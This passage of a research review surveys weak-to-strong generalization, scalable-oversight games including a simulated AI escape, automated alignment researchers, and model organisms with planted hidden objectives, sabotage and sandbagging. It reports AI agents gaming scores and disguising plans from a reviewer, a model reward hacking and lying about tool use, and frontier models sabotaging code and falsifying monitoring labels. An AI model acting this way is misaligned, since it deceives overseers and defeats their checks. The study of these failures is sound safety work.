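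Wentworth also raised his objection to training on human approval against Cotra's proposal. Another objection was that sandwiching resembles an old problem that people have not solved well. For example, a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law would write alone. Cotra agreed that looking good without being good is a major problem, and that data from the experts must stay out of training altogether. This is hard to ensure, because a model like GPT-3 has already been trained on a great deal of doctors' writing.

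### Replacing the people with a small model

Sandwiching needs human volunteers, which makes it slow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the weak supervisor instead, so that OpenAI's researchers could repeat the experiment as often as they liked. It has three steps:

1. They fine-tune a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak score.
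2. They fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the best they would expect from that model.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

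If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that scored 55% would have a PGR of −0.25. The measure becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, one percentage point of noise in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

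A student model can outperform the supervisor it is trained to copy. Burns and colleagues think this happens because a large model has already learned most of what the task requires from its original training, so the weak labels mainly have to indicate which task the researchers mean.

The students did consistently beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
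|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies themselves, without the ratings |

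The confidence reward let students keep their own answers when the labels disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But no single method worked on all three kinds of task, and results were worst on predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that today's methods of training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

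The students often improved at first, then got worse as they began to copy their supervisors' mistakes. On language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers. Researchers who use the proxy get feedback that the supervisors of a superhuman system would lack, and they have to avoid relying on it. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

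### Failures on unfamiliar material

Later researchers reproduced the basic effect with models that anyone can download. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks. It attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, which means that the supervisor and the student are right about different questions. Suppose the supervisor can answer 70 of 100 questions and the student can answer 60, with 45 in common. Together they can answer 85, so a student that learns from its supervisor without losing its own knowledge could beat both starting scores. If they could answer almost the same questions, the student would have little to gain.

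In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs distorted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19, the stronger model trained on those labels performed worse than the weak model. People supervising superhuman systems would often face the same problem as the weak model, since they would have to judge work unlike anything they had learned from.

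Jeon and colleagues' remedy was to train several weak supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, and this beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar material. But the method needs at least one supervisor that performs well on the new material. If all of them made the same mistake, as baseball scouts did when they overvalued speed, reweighting them would not correct it.

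*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to identify which weak labels are correct from a model's internal activity. It describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones, and says that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the material is unfamiliar. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that good results require a supervisor that is accurate and well calibrated on new examples. This is discouraging because people supervising superhuman systems may be neither accurate nor well calibrated.

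The student must also have learned the right things beforehand. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment on 154 saved versions of one model and 317 of another, taken at successive stages of their original training. The task was to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful. Early versions failed to beat their supervisor. Later versions did better, until the results levelled off and began to fluctuate. Success correlated strongly with how easily a simple classifier could read the right answer from the student's internal activity, with an R² of about 0.90 in one set of tests.

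This supports Burns and colleagues' explanation and suggests that researchers could tell in advance when weak supervision will work, though they would need correct labels to test the classifier. They also cannot assume that a larger or differently trained student will always do better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the student can beat its teacher in two separate ranges of conditions but fail between them.

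### Weak models that check instead of teach

A weak supervisor can also try to catch a stronger system misbehaving. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games in which one side, the guard, tried to stop the other from misbehaving undetected. In one game, the attacker hid a fault in a program and the guard looked for it. In another, two models debated a question and the guard decided who was right. Engels and colleagues rated general ability and skill at each game on the Elo scale, and fitted lines showing how skill rose with general ability.

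From those lines they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identity | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%. The oversight figures allow for chains in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, and the chance of success falls further for stronger systems.

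Debate worked best because better models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. The games are crude, though. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, and an AI narrator decided whether the simulated system had escaped. The debate game also relied on the two debaters opposing each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any real system. The large differences between the games are more informative, because they suggest that success with one form of oversight is poor evidence that another will work.

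### AI agents that do the experiments

Weak-to-strong training is a natural problem to give AI agents because experiments are quick and results are measured by a single score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes giving it to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents looked for ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from one with half a billion. They shared findings on a forum and submitted their trained models' answers to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

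Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of questions about which chat reply people preferred, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, since two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, and the researchers were adjusting old methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, so they could choose whatever happened to do well on the test questions.

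Results on other tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human result. The second method the researchers tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. One method they tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method in its summary but identifies it in the full report as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale.

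The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues disqualified these entries, but none of them had predicted any of the tricks. Shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside. The researchers had also expected many of the successful directions to fail. They wrote down no probabilities, so this isn't a measure of their skill, but it resembles the experts' poor results on the 45 pairs of research ideas.

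Every step the agents took depended on a score calculated from correct answers, and nobody could calculate such a score for a system whose work people can't judge. Anthropic accepts that it chose an unusually tidy problem. It hopes that methods that work across many tasks could later be used to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. That plan requires the methods to carry over, which they have done only some of the time so far.

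### Human errors are easier to copy

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. One concerns the kind of mistake a supervisor makes. Suppose two supervisors each mislabel 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions. The first makes its mistakes at random, so the right answer is the most likely label for every question, and a student that learns to predict the most likely label will be right. The second mislabels the longest 30%. A student that learns to predict its labels will answer those questions wrong, and its accuracy will fall as it gets better at predicting them.

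In a test on science questions, a student did little better than its supervisor when the supervisor was built so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. When the same number of mistakes were scattered at random, the student did much better. So you can't predict how well the student will do from the supervisor's accuracy alone.

In the main experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. This may not hold for human supervisors, because the students had trained on an enormous amount of human writing but never on the output of small models. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes, and could learn to give that answer instead of the true one. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 may be a mild example of this.

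People could avoid some of these errors by labelling only questions they find easy and hoping the model also does well on hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the harder ones.

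### Answers the student may have read

The other difficulty is that the student may have seen the answers, since simple science questions like those in the experiment very likely appear in some form in GPT-4's training text. Weak labels may easily bring out knowledge that people have already written down, but a superhuman system's most important knowledge might be things no one has ever written.

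Burns and colleagues made a start on this problem by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two newer models that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. So weak supervision can bring out an ability that no one had demonstrated to the student. However, people had chosen the categories and could recognise them, unlike knowledge that is beyond them.

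Burns and colleagues measured how well a student predicted which replies people prefer, but they did not train an assistant to produce replies that the student rated highly. Such training searches for replies that the student overrates, so a few errors could matter much more than the student's accuracy suggests. The students also had no known reason to hide what they could do. A future system might have one, and a high PGR on ordinary questions could not rule that out.

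### Results that would count against the proxy

The most direct check would be to replace the small model with people. Burns and colleagues suggest using eight- or nine-year-olds to supervise a strong model. If a student recovered much less of the gap from people's labels than from a small model's equally accurate labels, the published figures would be too optimistic. It would also matter whether the methods ranked in the same order under both kinds of supervision. A proxy that exaggerates every PGR can still help researchers choose a method, but one that changes the ranking could lead them to choose the wrong one.

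The games that Cotra excluded could provide another test, because their results show which answers are right even when no person can tell. Researchers could train a Go system through self-play alone, have amateurs label some positions as won or lost, and fine-tune the system on those labels. Having strong players finish the game from each position would then show whether the system had learned to judge positions at its own level or at the amateurs'. If it copied the amateurs after small models had succeeded as supervisors on the same task, that would be strong evidence that small models are a misleading proxy for humans. Success would be weaker evidence for the proxy, because much of the work people will need to supervise has no definite outcome like a win in Go.

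## Building models with known flaws

Weak-to-strong experiments can't show whether people would notice a system that was hiding something. Researchers can instead train an ordinary model to have a hidden flaw and see whether colleagues who don't know about the flaw can find it. They can't wait for a system that is already hiding something, because they might not recognise it.

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), proposed systematically building model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, and in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares the work to giving mice a disease to understand it.

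The main advantage of building a model with a known flaw is that researchers can check an auditor's findings against it. With naturally occurring misalignment, as Africa and Mani (2026) write in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the truth is often unknown. If an auditor reports that a company's new model is honest, nobody can confirm whether the report is right. If someone trained the model to deceive, its makers can check the report the same day. They can also score any attempt to remove the flaw. Hubinger and colleagues noted that making a new demonstration can take only a day, so researchers can create many practice cases, though these may not resemble real ones.

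Hubinger and colleagues expected model organisms to range in realism from those that show only that a behaviour is possible to those that give evidence of how likely it is to arise when developers are trying to avoid it. One of Africa and Mani's organisms falls in between. They trained a model on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, with no examples of the model agreeing with a falsehood. The model could learn from this either to check answers or just to agree, and it counts as sycophantic if it goes on to confirm wrong answers.

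### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit, in which the searchers didn't know what they were looking for. They gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing its reward model, the system that scores replies during training, and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that examined the model found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by inspecting features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model's internal activity. OpenAI's researchers used the same kind of tool to explain emergent misalignment.

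The auditors committed to an answer and then learned whether it was right. OpenAI never gave this sort of test to the people who felt uneasy about GPT-4o. But three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams also examined a model that had an objective to find, so the result can't show how often they would have "found" one in a harmless model.

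In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed at random would have had a one in ten chance of doing as well. These saboteurs were easier to catch than Marks and colleagues' model because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Hiding can make detection much harder. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another audit in which auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

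Human auditors are expensive, and each can audit a given model only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then used one of two methods to stop the models from admitting to it. This gave 56 models. After each investigation the agent could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

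The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the flawed model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the flawed model's internal activity helped less.

One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Another tool made the model write the user's next message, and the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

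### The training recipe changes the result

Sheshadri and colleagues' most important finding is that the agent's success depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the easiest type, it succeeded 86.6% of the time with the tool that wrote varied openings. On the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A researcher who had made only the easy models would have thought the problem of finding hidden behaviour was nearly solved.

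Some training recipes leave obvious traces in a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' internal activity before and after training on a single narrow subject. The difference revealed the subject even when the models were reading unrelated web pages. One model had learned to prefer cats by training only on lists of numbers, and the difference in its activity translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent that could see such differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

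Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the training method used to create a flaw affects how easy the flaw is to diagnose. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Some models were still easier to diagnose than others. No method was consistently the easiest to detect, but quirks worked into the model's original training data, which is probably closest to how a natural flaw would arise, were often among the hardest.

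They also trained new models to imitate the outputs of the flawed ones. One detection tool, an AI model that describes another model's internal activity in words, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators. The imitators showed the quirk about as often as the originals, but they had learned it from ordinary-looking conversations rather than from the odd training data that had made the originals easier to detect.

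Most of the best results in this study also required a version of the model without the quirk. Someone who plants a flaw always has such a version, but a company looking for a flaw that arose during months of training may not.

All this suggests that planted flaws are too easy to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that theirs may be. But unrealistic training can also make flaws harder to find, so a tool that fails on a model organism isn't necessarily a bad tool. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 models that decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. The original training had damaged the models, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from that of the model they started from. When the researchers retrained them more gently, a common tool for reading internal activity improved most at recovering the rule in the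 models whose general abilities recovered most. A researcher who had tested the tool only on the damaged models would have underrated it. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports damage to the general behaviour of other existing organisms, including AuditBench's.

To reduce these problems, Wang, Bau and Wallace check that a flawed model still reasons and chats like the original, and they blend its weights with the original's to undo some of the damage. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways. Neither remedy shows which way of building a flawed model produces flaws most like natural ones. To learn that, researchers would need natural flaws with known answers, and they build flawed models because they lack these.

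### Flaws that nobody planted

Some naturally occurring flaws do become known. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model in the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on automated code tests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, it increasingly lied about its use of tools, though nobody had given it examples of such lies. A comparison model that did not cheat lied less. In July 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

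These cases are a biased sample because they include only the natural flaws that somebody noticed. A tool that finds all of them might still miss the flaws that matter most.

The best evidence that skill at finding planted flaws carries over to natural ones comes from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One of its agents found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. The agent also found behaviours that Anthropic had reported in Claude 4, such as an unplanted tendency for conversations to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss". But spiritual bliss is conspicuous, and Claude wasn't trying to hide it, so this shows carry-over only to easier natural flaws.

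Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, offer another reply. They warn against extrapolating from models trained on one narrow subject, but point out that the later stages of a company's training are also much narrower than the first. A future system that schemed against its developers might also share some properties with narrowly trained models, such as scheming tendencies that are visible even when it isn't scheming. If so, planted flaws resemble natural ones more than critics assume, though nobody knows how much more.

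Models that recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 often did, are harder to audit, because a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass whatever it did elsewhere. Researchers can plant this behaviour too, and Sheshadri and colleagues list earlier model organisms that underperform on purpose or respond to signs of evaluation. Finding these is a harder test of an auditing method. But the researchers chose the signs that the planted model responds to, and a natural system could respond to signs they never thought of, including features common to all model organism experiments.

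### Automated researchers and ten natural flaws

Researchers can practise fixing a flaw without planting it once they have found it in a model and can measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using AI agents in place of human researchers. They chose ten failures that small, publicly available models already showed: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, power-seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, obeying prompts designed to get round safety training, and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

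For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, shared the score with the others and tried again. The agents were told which benchmarks to improve but never saw the test questions. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

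closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model resists pressure to lie on 50% of questions before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 80% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across them. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 43% but the geometric mean is 33%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the score is zero. Using the geometric mean made it hard to score well by exploiting a single benchmark.

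The fixes held up well on unseen tests. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all tests where an AI auditor invented scenarios and talked to the model over one or several turns. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over.

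The fixes made the models worse at following instructions. This ability fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method did not pass if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but the tests were so small that a fall of up to about 11 points could still pass.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and submitted 30 ideas in total, covering seven of the failures. Chen's team then carried out each idea faithfully and scored it. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

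As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't a direct comparison. The agents could learn from each result, but the people had to submit a plan without seeing any, so they couldn't iterate, which the experts in TasteVal did well. Luck also favoured the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good, the best would have scored about 2.6 standard deviations above their average through noise alone, compared with about 1 for the best of four human ideas.

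On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both relied on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. They differed mainly in the refinements. In that case at least, the human researcher had judged the direction well but lacked the chance to try things.

Another of the study's experiments gave less support to human judgment. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas, letting the agents drop an idea after giving it a fair try, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This is consistent with the finding that experts who compared 45 pairs of research ideas did about as well as chance. The starting idea may not matter much when trying one takes half an hour.

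The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of Anthropic's page for the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that limit. The limit is important. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that research without such scores could produce results that look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next system when they had not. Even with scores to check against, 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck, and in a few, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer.

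### Whether people or their tools improve

Model organisms could train human judgment, because researchers can check their guesses against the known flaws. So far these models have mostly been used to develop tools. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent ran more than 11,000 investigations, while the four human teams in the 2025 audit had one each. Researchers who build auditing tools learn from these results which tools work, but designing tools is a different skill from sensing that something is wrong with an unfamiliar model.

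Yet the agents' failures suggest that this second skill would be useful. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. A tool gave the agents summaries that described this, but they mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. By Simon's account, an experienced auditor would find the right hypothesis by recognising a pattern, which requires having seen many before. Someone who had audited all 56 models would have seen 14 behaviours, all chosen by the same group of researchers.

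An auditor could practise with few resources on a larger and more varied collection of models, as long as some were harmless and different groups had planted the flaws in the others. If the auditor wrote down a forecast for each model, as OpenAI's testers could before a launch, results from fifty models would show whether the auditor's confidence predicted their accuracy, at least for planted flaws.

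Researchers can also practice on natural flaws, though more slowly. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI system to forecast which failures a model's next generation will have, using only what developers knew about the previous one, and checking its forecasts against past generations. Human researchers could do the same, but they could check only a few forecasts a year, and none about flaws that nobody noticed.
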